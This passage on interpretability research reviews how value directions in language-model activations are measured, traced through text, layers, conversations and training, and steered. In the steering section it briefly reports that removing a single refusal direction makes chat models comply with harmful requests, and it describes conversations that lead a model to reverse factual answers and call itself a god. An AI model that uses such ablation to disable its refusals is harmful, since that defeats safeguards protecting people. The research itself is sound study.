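In 2024, Xu and colleagues measured transfer between languages by comparing the old direction with one built from the new texts. They tested seven concepts in 16 languages, using three families of models from 2022 and 2023: LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. About 90% of LLaMA2's training data was English, compared with 30% of BLOOMZ's. The concepts were fairness, truthfulness, harmfulness, toxicity, commonsense morality, deontology (duty-based ethics) and utilitarianism, so the study concerns moral concepts more than values in Schwartz's sense.

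The team used Google Translate to translate the English datasets into the other 15 languages. For each language, they built a direction and measured how often the positive text in a test pair scored higher than its partner. Every model reached at least 65% in every language that its training data included. The lowest score came from the smallest BLOOMZ model on Chichewa, a Bantu language that made up only 0.00007% of the training data. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in 10 of 12 languages.

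This accuracy is easier to achieve than an AUROC of the same size, because each text is compared only with its partner. In the example of the unnamed acts, the expressing scores were 3, 2 and 1 and the contrast scores were 2.5, 1.5 and 0. If the texts are paired in that order, every expressing text scores higher than its partner, so the accuracy is 100%, while the AUROC was 0.67. Pairing removes the effect of anything the two texts share, such as a topic that raises both scores. This is a fair test of whether the information is present, but a new text in Finnish would have no partner to compare it with.

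To test transfer, the team applied the direction from one language to the texts of another and subtracted the accuracy of the second language's own direction:

transfer from A to B = accuracy of A's direction on B − accuracy of B's direction on B

In LLaMA2 and Qwen, a direction from a language with a lot of training data tended to work at least as well on a language with less data as that language's own direction, but the reverse was seldom true. In BLOOMZ, transfer between languages was more even, except for the languages with very little data.

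The measure can mislead whether it is negative or positive. To use invented figures, if the English direction gets 79% on Tamil and Tamil's own direction gets 80%, the difference is negative, although the English direction clearly works. If the English direction gets 62% on Chichewa and Chichewa's own gets 60%, the difference is positive, although neither direction works well. A study should therefore publish both accuracies along with the difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unequal starting accuracy could exaggerate the one-way pattern, but argue from a further analysis that it isn't the only cause.

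The directions were most alike across languages in the middle layers. In LLaMA2, the English direction differed from the others, which resembled each other more. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least data (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) differed most from the rest, but Tamil and Telugu, which are related, had very similar directions, as did Swahili and Chichewa. In general, related languages had similar directions only when the team compared languages with similar amounts of training data. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the correlation between the similarity of two languages' directions and their family relationship was 0.77 in that comparison and −0.04 over all language pairs.

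These results are limited as evidence about values because the statements were machine-translated. A translated statement keeps the situation, the argument and often the word order of the English one, so the test changes little besides the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues say that translation ignores cultural differences, and suggest that the errors of an English direction in another language might partly reflect differences in values. Their data can't separate that from bad translation or a poor direction. Texts that people wrote in each language, with labels from readers who speak it, could help separate these explanations. The *ValuesML* sentences come close to this, although their languages also differ in other ways.

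The AUROC should also be computed separately for each language. German texts may all score a few points lower than English ones just because the activations differ by language. If the languages were pooled, English contrast texts would then score higher than German texts that express the value, even if the direction orders the texts perfectly within each language.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* provides more recent evidence from steering. It uses English-based directions to steer models as they answer Schwartz's questionnaire and a set of dilemmas in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and reports that the effect on the models' values generalises to these languages. This suggests that English directions influence what a model writes in other languages, but it doesn't establish that the same directions can identify which Korean texts express a value.

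### Replies with and without an instruction

The last test in the plan uses the model's own replies. They are a new genre, and unlike other texts, they raise the question of whether the model expresses a value on its own or because of a prompt. A chatbot may recommend the flat with the solid front door because of patterns from its training, or because the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) includes "You value security." The two replies can be identical, but the model's activations will differ.

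The instruction can distort a test if only one side has it. Suppose that the average projection scores on the security direction are as follows:

| | Replies that express security | Replies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3 | 1 |
| Instruction to value security | 5 | 3 |

Within each row the gap is 2. If the researcher compares instructed replies that express security with uninstructed replies that don't, the gap is 4, and half of it comes from the instruction. Here, an instructed reply that doesn't express security scores as high as an uninstructed reply that does. The study should compute a separate AUROC for each row and report how far the instruction shifts the scores of replies that don't express the value. If the scores were 1 and 1 without the instruction and 4 and 4 with it, the direction would detect only the instruction.

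*Dual Mechanisms* collected the instructed replies for its prompted directions using 500 system prompts, made from five templates and 100 wordings of each value's definition. It chose one prompt at random for every question. The prompted and unprompted directions for a value had a positive cosine similarity at every layer. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions typically lies within about 0.02 of zero, and even a small positive cosine would be unlikely by chance.

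Some of this overlap may come from the method, since both directions were built with the same questions and the same judge. If the replies that express achievement are mostly career advice in both cases, both directions will partly represent the topic of career advice. One can test this by splitting the questions into two halves that cover different topics, building the uninstructed direction from one half, and scoring instructed replies to the other. A high AUROC on this test would be much better evidence that the two kinds of expression share a representation.

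To find what each direction has that the other lacks, the paper subtracts the overlap:

v_unprompted − ((v_unprompted · v_prompted) / (v_prompted · v_prompted)) v_prompted

If the unprompted direction is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, 4), their dot product is 13 and the prompted vector's squared length is 25, so the formula subtracts 0.52 × (3, 4) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). Steering with the remainder of the unprompted direction made the model's vocabulary more varied, while steering with the remainder of the prompted direction made the model more obedient. The second result makes sense because, when the prompt asks for a value, the replies that express it are also the ones that obeyed the prompt, so the difference in means contains obedience along with the value.

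The remainders can be tested for what they detect as well as for their effect in steering. If the remainder of the prompted direction separates replies that follow an instruction to write in rhyme from replies that ignore it, it is responding to obedience, and a security score that includes it will rise whenever the model follows an instruction.

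## Following the value through a text, a conversation and training

The tests so far gave each text one score. The same direction can also score each token of a text, each layer of the model, each turn of a conversation or each version of a model saved during training. A plot of these scores is a trace of the value. A trace takes little work to produce but is harder to interpret, because a score can fall either when the value fades or when the direction stops measuring it.

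### Through a text

To trace a value through a text, the researcher computes a projection score for each token and plots the scores in reading order. Scores for a matched contrast text belong on the same axes, because some tokens, such as the first, have unusual activations in any text.

To check whether the peaks fall in the right places, the researcher needs marks from a reader. The *ValuesML* annotators highlighted the words that expressed a value, so one could compute an AUROC for the tokens inside a highlight against those outside it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate every word from 0 to 6 instead. Their printed example is a 66-token explanation of patriotism by Qwen3-8B:

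| Rating | Words |
|---|---|
| 6 | patriotism |
| 4 | nation, values, history, unite, shared, identity, belonging, citizens and four others |
| 3 | understand, loyalty, common, people and others |
| 2 | sentence, about, blind, and |
| 1 | not, individual, perspectives |
| 0 | It |

GPT-4o gave "understand" a 3, even though the word comes six tokens before "patriotism". GPT-4o was given the whole paragraph, but the model under study processes text from left to right, so its activation for "understand" can't reflect a word that comes later. Even an accurate trace would therefore disagree with the rating there. For a fair comparison, the rater should see the text only up to the word it is rating.

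Pooling tokens from many texts can also make a trace look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose layers by the correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings on held-out explanations. Suppose half of such a set is about the value, with ratings like those in the example, and the other half is rated 0 throughout. A probe that gave 2.6, the example's average, to every token in the first half and 0 to every token in the second would reach a correlation of about 0.84, even though its predictions never changed within a text. Computing the correlation separately for each text avoids this.

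Zhang and colleagues average over tokens because single activations carry diffuse signals, which is a good reason to smooth a trace. But averaging a whole text hides where the value occurs. Here are three invented letters of four sentences each:

| Letter | Security score of each sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions safety throughout | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Describes a holiday and demands a new lock | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 2 |
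| Starts with safety and ends by dismissing it | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 2 |

If the holiday letter had 16 sentences, its average would drop to 0.5, although the demand for the lock would be just as firm. A study can report the highest-scoring sentence as well as the average. But longer texts have more chances to contain a high-scoring sentence, so the contrast texts need to be the same length.

Within a single text, the direction, layer and scale stay fixed. Only the baseline needs recomputing, using contrast texts with similar kinds of words in similar positions. A dip often means only that the model has reached a function word. GPT-4o gave "and" a 2 all four times it occurred in the patriotism example, even within a phrase about belonging and community.

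### Through the layers

In the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the correlation between predictions and ratings rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined or fluctuated. The depth of the peak varied greatly between models, but within each model, the layers they chose for steering the ten values were at most three apart, so one value's profile is a reasonable first guess for another's.

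Raw projection scores would give a different profile, because activations grow as they pass through the layers. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations in OLMo-2 1B were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise until the moral probes failed. Late layers seemed to tolerate roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early layers, but the ratio fell to about 2 when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations. To correct for this growth in a value trace, one can divide each layer's scores by the standard deviation of the contrast texts' scores at that layer.

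The direction itself can also turn. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so directions at neighbouring layers should be similar, but the updates accumulate. (Zhang and colleagues read the output of each layer's neurons, which is only the update, so there is less reason to expect their probes to carry over even one layer.)

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied such turning with true and false statements. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie, and computed a difference in means between true and false statements at every layer, separately for each instruction. Up to about layer 9 of 32, the two directions were nearly parallel. They then moved apart, became perpendicular, and in later layers were almost opposite. The study summarises this as the largest drop in cosine similarity from an early layer to a late one:

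r = max (c_i − c_j), with i in the first half of the layers and j in the second

Here c_i is the cosine between the two directions at layer i, and r can range from 0 to 2. To get a p-value, the team shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed r each time.

| Task | Prompts | Average r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Giving left and right from another person's viewpoint | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
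| Agreeing with the user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Answering wrongly for lack of knowledge | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Yang and colleagues say that the directions also rotate when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, but shuffled labels gave at least as large a drop in 63% of cases. The last task, meant as a control without rotation, passed the test. Yang and colleagues point out that a single direction describes the model's unknown facts poorly, which makes the cosine hard to interpret there. The results for lying and viewpoints are much stronger.

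These cosines compare two directions at the same layer. The study did not apply a direction from one layer at another, but its result matters for anyone who does. The angle between the two directions can change from one layer to another only if at least one of them turns. A drop of 1.45 in the cosine requires the angle to change by at least 93 degrees, so one of the directions must have turned by at least 46 degrees, leaving a cosine of at most 0.69 with its earlier self. Where the two go from parallel to opposite, one of them must have turned by at least 90 degrees, and its early version would be useless or misleading at the later layer.

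Nobody appears to have repeated this with values. One could instruct a model to argue for security or against it, and compare the security directions from the two instructions layer by layer. Until then, it is safer to rebuild the direction at every layer from the same statements, with the same token rule and estimator, and to plot the AUROC on held-out statements and the cosine between each layer's direction and the one the study uses. If a direction from layer 15 gives low scores at layer 25 while a rebuilt one separates the statements well, the value is still readable at layer 25, but along a different direction.

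### Through a conversation

As a conversation grows, each new activation reflects more earlier text, and a direction built from isolated sentences has never met activations of that kind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what happens in Gemma 3 27B, mostly with directions for factuality. They worked in four steps:

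1. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were equally often right. Some were generic ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and others concerned the topic of one conversation ("Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences).
2. They put each question to the model with both possible answers and kept the activation at the answer token.
3. They trained a linear probe on generic questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.
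4. They applied the fixed probe to other questions after each turn of a conversation.

The summary measure is a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, right answer) − φ(qᵢ, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher overall.

In the simplest test, the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for false answers, and two examples follow. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. Perhaps the probe had learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which changes on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and fitted a new direction that still worked under that prompt.

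This direction still reversed in longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For questions on the topic, the margin became negative. For generic questions, it stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers show the same split:

| Share of right answers | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
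|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The team replayed both conversations from existing scripts as if Gemma had written them. Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. When a script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing at that moment, and doubt that its underlying knowledge has changed. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion one almost none, so a check on a small model may give false reassurance.

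The closest test on values is the study's direction for "ethics", built from yes/no questions about ethics. It reversed on opposite day in Gemma 3 27B and, more noisily, in Qwen3 14B. But ethics is much broader than a value such as security, and the team didn't report on this direction in the longer conversations. No published study seems to have built a direction for a named value and followed it through a conversation.

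Studies that follow values over many turns have scored the text of the replies. In one condition of *Model vs. User* (2026), one model's value score fell from 2.10 in the first reply to between 0.1 and 0.4 in later replies. Llama-70B's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while Llama-8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted a model, in the first turn only, to strongly favour or reject benevolence, then asked it 100 questions. Over 50 repetitions, the replies drifted towards neutral in both cases. Scores along a benevolence direction would probably fall in such a conversation too, but the fall alone wouldn't show whether the replies or the direction had changed.

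Planted statements can separate these possibilities. After each turn, the researcher makes copies of the conversation and adds one held-out statement to each copy, so that the original continues undisturbed. Half of the statements express the value and half are contrasts. If their average scores are m₁ and m₀, and the model's actual reply scores s, the reply's relative position is

(s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

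Suppose that in turn 1 the planted security statements average 5, the contrasts average 1, and the reply scores 4, for a position of 0.75. By turn 10, the reply's score has fallen to 2. What that means depends on the planted statements:

| Expressing statements at turn 10 | Contrast statements at turn 10 | Position of the reply | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | The reply expresses less security |
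| 3 | −1 | 0.75 | All scores have shifted down and the reply is unchanged |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | The direction no longer separates the statements, so the score means nothing |
| 1 | 5 | 0.75 | The direction has reversed and the reply is unchanged |

The planted statements must concern the topic of the conversation, because the generic questions did not reveal the reversal in the experiments with Gemma. Even then, adding a statement may slightly change the model's role, a problem Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge for their questions. The researcher should keep the direction and layer fixed throughout the conversation but recompute m₁ and m₀ at every turn. If the planted statements stop separating, the researcher needs a new direction built from statements in that context.

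### Through training

Most developers release only finished models, but the Allen Institute for AI also published 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 training steps up to step 36,000. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six moral-foundation directions from the same sentence pairs, then measured the probes' accuracy and the directions' average cosine similarity over layers 6 to 15.

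| Training step | Mean cosine between foundations | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement of the directions settles before accuracy does. By step 2,000 the cosine had reached its later range, while accuracy still had about ten points to gain. But the lead was only a few thousand steps, and "settles" is too strong, since the cosine then fell by about 13% while accuracy hardly moved. The average cosine also can't show whether the same pairs of foundations stayed close. Part of the early rise may come from a drop in noise, since noise lowers the cosines and is probably greatest in directions from a barely trained model.

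High accuracy can also reflect different abilities at different stages of training. In the companion study, Reblitz-Richardson compared two kinds of sentence pairs. In the standard pairs, a single loaded word differs, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the other kind, the verb stays the same and milder words decide the moral meaning, as when someone lies to their parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The probe for the standard pairs began to work at step 1,000, and the probe for the second kind at about step 5,000 (between 4,000 and 7,000, depending on the random seed). Similarly, a security direction from an early checkpoint might respond to words like "safe" well before the model's activations distinguish a locked door from a jammed one.

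Accuracy can miss changes that happen after it levels off. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model on three sets of texts: moral stories, plain moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral texts. Peak accuracy afterwards was 0.74 or 0.75 for all three. In the noise test, 10 of 16 layers were fragile after training on the plain statements, compared with 6 or 7 after training on either of the other sets. Comparing checkpoints with this test also requires the correction for activation size, which removed much of the apparent change in robustness after accuracy levelled off.

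To trace a value through training, the researcher should keep the statements, the split, the layers and the random seed fixed, and rebuild the direction at every checkpoint. The test texts should include some without the value's usual vocabulary. The researcher can also test a direction from one checkpoint on the next, which the OLMo studies didn't do. If the old direction's scores fall while the rebuilt direction does as well as before, the model has changed how it represents the value. If both directions fail only on the texts without the usual vocabulary, the activations may still reflect the value's words but no longer the value in context.

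## Changing the direction to see whether the model uses it

The tests so far read the model's activations and leave them unchanged. A direction could pass all of them and still have no bearing on what the model writes, because each later layer responds only to the parts of an activation that its own weights pick out. Suppose that an activation has two entries, one for how strongly a text expresses security and one for whether it mentions a low price. If the model's log-odds of recommending the flat with the solid front door are

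0 × security + 1.5 × price

then a probe can read security perfectly, but the recommendation depends on price alone.

We should expect unused information of this kind, because the model learned to continue all sorts of text, and a value that matters for the next line of a novel doesn't matter for converting a recipe into grams. Only changing the activations can show whether an answer depends on the value.

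### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

a′ = a + αv̂

Here v̂ is the value direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the change. A positive α pushes towards the value and a negative α pushes away from it. The researcher also has to choose which layers and tokens to apply the change to. Yu and colleagues applied it to the last token at one layer, while ConVA applies it to every token in most layers, so the same α can be a much larger intervention in one study than in another.

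Removal sets the projection score to zero:

a′ = a − (v̂ · a)v̂

A score of 0 along the direction isn't always neutral. If contrast texts average 4 and texts that express the value average 6, a score of 0 is far from both, and that alone may make the model behave strangely. It is safer to set every score to the contrast average m, with a′ = a + (m − v̂ · a)v̂. Later layers can write the value back into the residual stream, so the researcher should repeat this step at each of them.

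Adding the direction shows that it can influence the output, possibly at strengths that no real text produces. Removing it shows whether the output depends on it at its natural strength. If an answer stays the same after removal, the model may not use the value for that answer, or it may have a second copy of the value along a direction that the study didn't find.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Studies of values have mostly added vectors, sometimes with a negative strength. A large negative strength pushes the model past neutral, so it doesn't show how the model behaves when the value is merely absent.

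### How hard to push

With a fixed strength, an activation that already expresses security gets the same push as one that doesn't. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* replaces the fixed strength with a calculation. Its probe gives each activation a probability of expressing the value, the sigmoid of w · a + b, and the researcher sets a target probability P₀. Moving a distance ε along w raises w · a + b by ε‖w‖, so the push that just reaches the target is

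ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w · a + b)) / ‖w‖

If the probe already gives P₀ or more, ε is 0. No shorter vector in any other direction could reach the target.

Suppose that the probe gives log-odds of −1, a probability of 0.27, that its weight vector has length 2 and that the target is 0.9. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, so the push is (2.20 + 1)/2 = 1.60. Other activations need more or less:

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Push needed for 0.9 |
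|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 3.60 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 |

ConVA does this at every layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate on test texts, except the last five. A change at one layer stays in the residual stream, so a smaller change may be enough at the next. A separate classifier, which the paper calls a gate, first scores the prompt for the value. If the score is below a threshold, ConVA makes no change.

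The push is the smallest that raises the probe's score to the target, which is different from the smallest that changes the model's answer. The rule also treats all tokens alike, so the activation for "the" gets a push if the probe scores it below the target. The size of the push depends on the target, which ConVA sets separately for each value and model. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the target ranges from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, which gives pushes of 1.50 and 2.33 for the example activation. For other models, the paper allows targets as extreme as 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which would require a push of about 17.8. The gate's thresholds vary even more, from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. If anyone tuned these settings on the questions used for the final scores, the scores are too high.

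### Controls for a steering experiment

An answer that changes under steering may have changed because the push disturbed the model, and any other push might have done the same. The basic control is a set of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. Random vectors often do little, however, so a badly built value direction may beat them easily. Vectors for other values, built by the same procedure, are a harder test. Here are invented results for a model that chooses between a safer flat and a livelier one:

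| Vector added (all of length 1.6) | Safer flat chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Random (average of 50) | 42% |
| Benevolence | 61% |
| Security | 70% |

The security vector adds 30 points compared with no steering, but 9 compared with the benevolence vector. The other 21 points could come from something the two vectors share, such as a tendency to give decisive answers.

The format of the questions can create a shared effect like this. ConVA's paper prints ten of its test questions for achievement, such as whether to work for high performance at the cost of one's health, and "yes" favours achievement in all ten. A vector that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would therefore score well on them without representing achievement. Half of the questions should be worded so that "yes" counts against the value.

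The strength α needs to be tested at several values, both positive and negative. If the model uses the direction, its answers should shift steadily as α rises and shift the opposite way when α is negative, at least over a moderate range. Yu and colleagues found this pattern on a moral foundations questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. They chose the layer by how well the answers tracked α, so some of the regularity comes from that selection. Performance on a general knowledge test held up when the change was no more than about a fifth of the activation's size. In *Steering Geometry*, accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B peaked at a strength between 15 and 20 and then declined, so testing a single strength can't show whether a larger one would raise or lower accuracy.

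Fluency and general ability need separate checks because a model can lose one and keep the other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that vectors from prompted replies can also affect tasks unrelated to values. When a language model judges the answers, people should also rate a sample of them.

### What ConVA achieved

ConVA's test set has 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values, all written by GPT-4o, which also judged whether each answer prioritized the value and whether it was fluent. With ConVA, at least 97% of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers were fluent for every value, and the paper reports an average relative improvement of 29.6% in the success rate. For the other models with published figures, the improvements range from 13.8% to 98.5%.

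Three people also rated 100 answers from each of three methods. One method tells the model in the prompt that it has a high level of the value, and another adds a difference-in-means vector at a fixed strength.

| | Prompt | Fixed strength | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer gives priority to the value | 30–43% | 47–52% | 79–87% |
| Answer is fluent | 99–100% | 85–86% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the three raters. Their majority vote matched GPT-4o's verdict on the value in 94% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, so GPT-4o seems reliable as a judge for this task. An example about whether to celebrate traditional holidays shows what the ratings measure. The unsteered model gave pros and cons. With a fixed strength, the model recommended celebrating but wrote "holays" for "holidays". With ConVA, it praised the celebrations in clean prose and left out the cons.

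Without its gate, ConVA lowered the model's score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.476 to 0.272. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25. With the gate, the score was 0.455. The gate limits the drop by switching steering off, so this result doesn't show how accurately the model answers when steering is on. For example, whether a town should build a flood barrier is a question about both security and facts, and a steered answer might sound fluent but get the facts wrong. The paper treats all four subjects as unrelated to the ten values, although they include business ethics and jurisprudence.

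ConVA succeeded about as often when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value as it did without that instruction. This is useful for controlling a model, but as evidence about representation it shows only that the push was stronger than the prompt.

The paper doesn't report steering with random vectors or testing one value's vector on questions about another value. The closest control is the direction from unmatched sentences, which steered the model less well. That comparison can't rule out that the matched direction also makes the model generally more likely to take the side the question proposes.

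### Why abstract descriptions did not move

Zhang and colleagues steered the model with probes trained on abstract explanations of ten values. While the model read a text, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations, and then asked it whether the text was related to the value. To test decisions, they described a dilemma and asked the model to choose between two actions. They recorded the probability of the answer that favoured the value.

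One text describes a baker who adds a bun to soldiers' orders because his own son is serving. Qwen3-8B judged this unrelated to patriotism both without steering and at a strength of −4. At +4, it answered that the gesture could be seen as an expression of patriotism. Across texts, positive strengths raised the average probability for events and decisions, and negative ones lowered it. For abstract explanations, the average stayed near 50% at every strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values, once encoded, work as "stable representational anchors" that steering doesn't move, while their application to particular cases can change.

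The two groups of texts differed in a way that could produce this result by itself. The model was already almost certain about the abstract explanations, because half of them concerned sentences about the value and half concerned unrelated sentences. The event stories were meant to be ambiguous, and the researchers also deleted the events and decisions on which the model was too certain, so the remaining probabilities were spread around 50%. They didn't do this for the abstract texts. The same push in log-odds has very different effects on the two groups:

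| Probability before | After adding 2 to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |

If half of the abstract texts start at 0.999 and half at 0.001, their average rises from 0.500 to 0.504, a change too small to see in a plot. A set of events that all start at 0.5 would rise to 0.88, even though the representation would be equally easy to move in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues report that the abstract judgments were polarized, and they offer a second explanation: these texts may lie in a region where the push has hardly any visible effect. This is close to the ceiling effect, and I think it needs fewer assumptions than the explanation based on anchors.

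The anchor reading could still be right. To test it, one could write abstract explanations whose relation to the value is unclear, filter them the same way as the events, and compare shifts in log-odds instead of probabilities.

The results for events and decisions also need a control for the answer format. In the relevance test, the answer that favours the value is always "yes", and in the generated dilemmas, the prompt made option A the one that reflects the value. Unless the researchers swapped the options before testing, a vector that pushes the model towards "yes" and "A" would produce the same rising curves. Some of the printed answers are consistent with this. For example, with positive steering, the model answered that the story of the egotistical scientist is related to courage because it contrasts courage with ego. In a dilemma about a dessert, Llama-3-8B gave the letter of one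 option and the wording of the other, so the recorded letter doesn't always show what the model chose.

### What happens to the other values

Even with a fair answer format, success on the target value is weak evidence that the study found the right representation. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing the safer flat are

1 × security + 2 × threat

A vector that represents only threat would then steer the choice twice as well as a security vector of the same length, so a test that measures only the effect on the target value would rank the wrong vector higher.

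The optimised vectors in *Steering Geometry*, whose layout didn't match Schwartz's circle, run this risk because of how they are made. In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's second model, they also had less effect on the target value than the methods based on activations. They raised the share of answers expressing the value by 6.0 to 7.5 percentage points, against 17.6 for difference in means and 19.9 for sparse features. *Steering Geometry* nonetheless describes the optimised vectors as comparable to those methods on the target value.

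The study therefore also measured what steering towards one value does to the other 19:

1. Steer towards one value, such as security.
2. Measure how much more or less often the model picks the answer that expresses another value, such as tradition.
3. Repeat this for all 380 ordered pairs of values.
4. Subtract each vector's average effect and each tested value's average gain, because some vectors raise everything and some values are easy to raise.
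5. Check whether what remains falls steadily as the two values get further apart on the circle.

Finally, the study averages the effects at each of the ten possible distances and computes a rank correlation, which is 1 if the effect falls with each increase in distance. In Qwen3.5-9B, the methods based on activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the optimised vectors between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the methods based on activations scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the optimised vectors scored below zero, so they tended to help opposed values more than neighbouring ones.

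*Steering Geometry* concludes that methods that match the theory raise compatible values and lower opposed ones. But these effects are measured after subtracting the average effect across values, so "lower" may mean only "raise by less". For example, if the security vector raises tradition by 9 points, stimulation by 3 and the average value by 6, the adjusted effects are +3 for tradition and −3 for stimulation, even though the model chooses stimulation more often than before.

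The test is also not fully independent of the layout, because two vectors that nearly coincide will change the model in nearly the same way. If a method's vectors for neighbouring values lie close together, steering towards one value will tend to promote its neighbours too. Arguments with several labels may bring the vectors closer still. The test still gives evidence that the layout affects the model's choices. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, the layout's match with the circle predicted these side effects better than success on the target did, but its correlation was only 0.06 higher on one measure and 0.18 higher on another.

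Yu and colleagues found that steering along moral foundations also shifted the models' answers on Schwartz's questionnaire and on a question about political ideology. The binding foundations were associated with conservatism, as they are in people. They also compared each full direction with a vector made from the ten sparse features closest to it. In 17 of 20 cases, the ten-feature vector moved the questionnaire answers more. Much of a difference-in-means direction may therefore consist of components that the model doesn't use for these answers.

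They also found that reading and steering can give different results. In Mistral-7B, instruction tuning raised the effect of steering from 0.13 to 2.62 on their scale, while the separation of Reddit posts about sanctity grew by only 0.25 standard deviations. Untuned models may be poor at answering questionnaires, in which case we can infer little about their representations from the 0.13.

### Representing a value and holding it

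A study that passes all these tests for security has shown that the model represents security and that the representation can affect its answers. It has not shown that the model holds security as a value. A model could represent security without valuing it, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being greedy. A value in Schwartz's sense also has a rank among its holder's other values. ConVA found directions for ten values in the same model and steered with all of them, including pairs that conflict. If a usable direction were enough to show that a model holds a value, the model would hold all ten, and we would learn nothing about which one prevails when they conflict.

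Zhang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the models genuinely understand values and that this understanding supports coherent decisions. Their evidence is that probes transfer from explanations to events and that steering changes decisions. Yu and colleagues contrast an internal moral framework with "moral mimicry", the copying of moral language without a stable organisation behind it, and take their separable, steerable directions as evidence against mimicry. The directions are evidence against shallow copying of phrases. But a model that skilfully imitates many different people would also need organised representations of what those people care about, so the same evidence is consistent with skilled mimicry.

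ConVA's paper concludes, more cautiously, that a model may have some understanding of human values and their relations without adhering to a consistent set of them. For the inconsistency, it relies on *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, ICLR 2025), which compared how values rank and correlate in models' answers and in human data. The match depended on the prompt, and became close when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who stresses a particular value.

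A sceptic concludes that the prompt supplies the priorities and the model fills in the rest of the character. A defender can reply that the answers form a human pattern once the role is fixed, and that people's priorities also shift between work and home. They disagree partly about whether the values belong to the model or to the role it plays, since a role could have stable values even if the model as a whole has none.

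Another approach starts from the model's answers and makes no claim about its activations. The ten-entry profiles in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) show the relative priority of the values, which a single direction does not. If a model's profile stays the same across wordings, roles and situations, that is a reason to attribute the priorities to the model itself, but if it changes with the system prompt, it describes the prompted character.

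*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniVaR, which encodes a model's replies to value-related questions as one vector, and uses it to compare models across 25 languages. The vector represents the values in the replies together, so it has no direction for security that one could add to an activation. It can show that two models, or one model in two languages, answer differently, but someone has to read the answers to find out which values differ. Like a questionnaire profile, it gives no information about what inside the model produces the answers.

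Steering results don't settle whether a model holds a value. A model whose choice reverses after slight steering may still have held the value, since electrical stimulation of the brain can change a person's choices too, and we don't conclude that the person had no values before. Resistance to steering might be more informative. ConVA and the methods it was compared with succeeded less often with power than with the other values. The paper attributes this to properties of the models, such as their training data. Training could also have given the models a disposition against seeking power, but nobody has tested that explanation.

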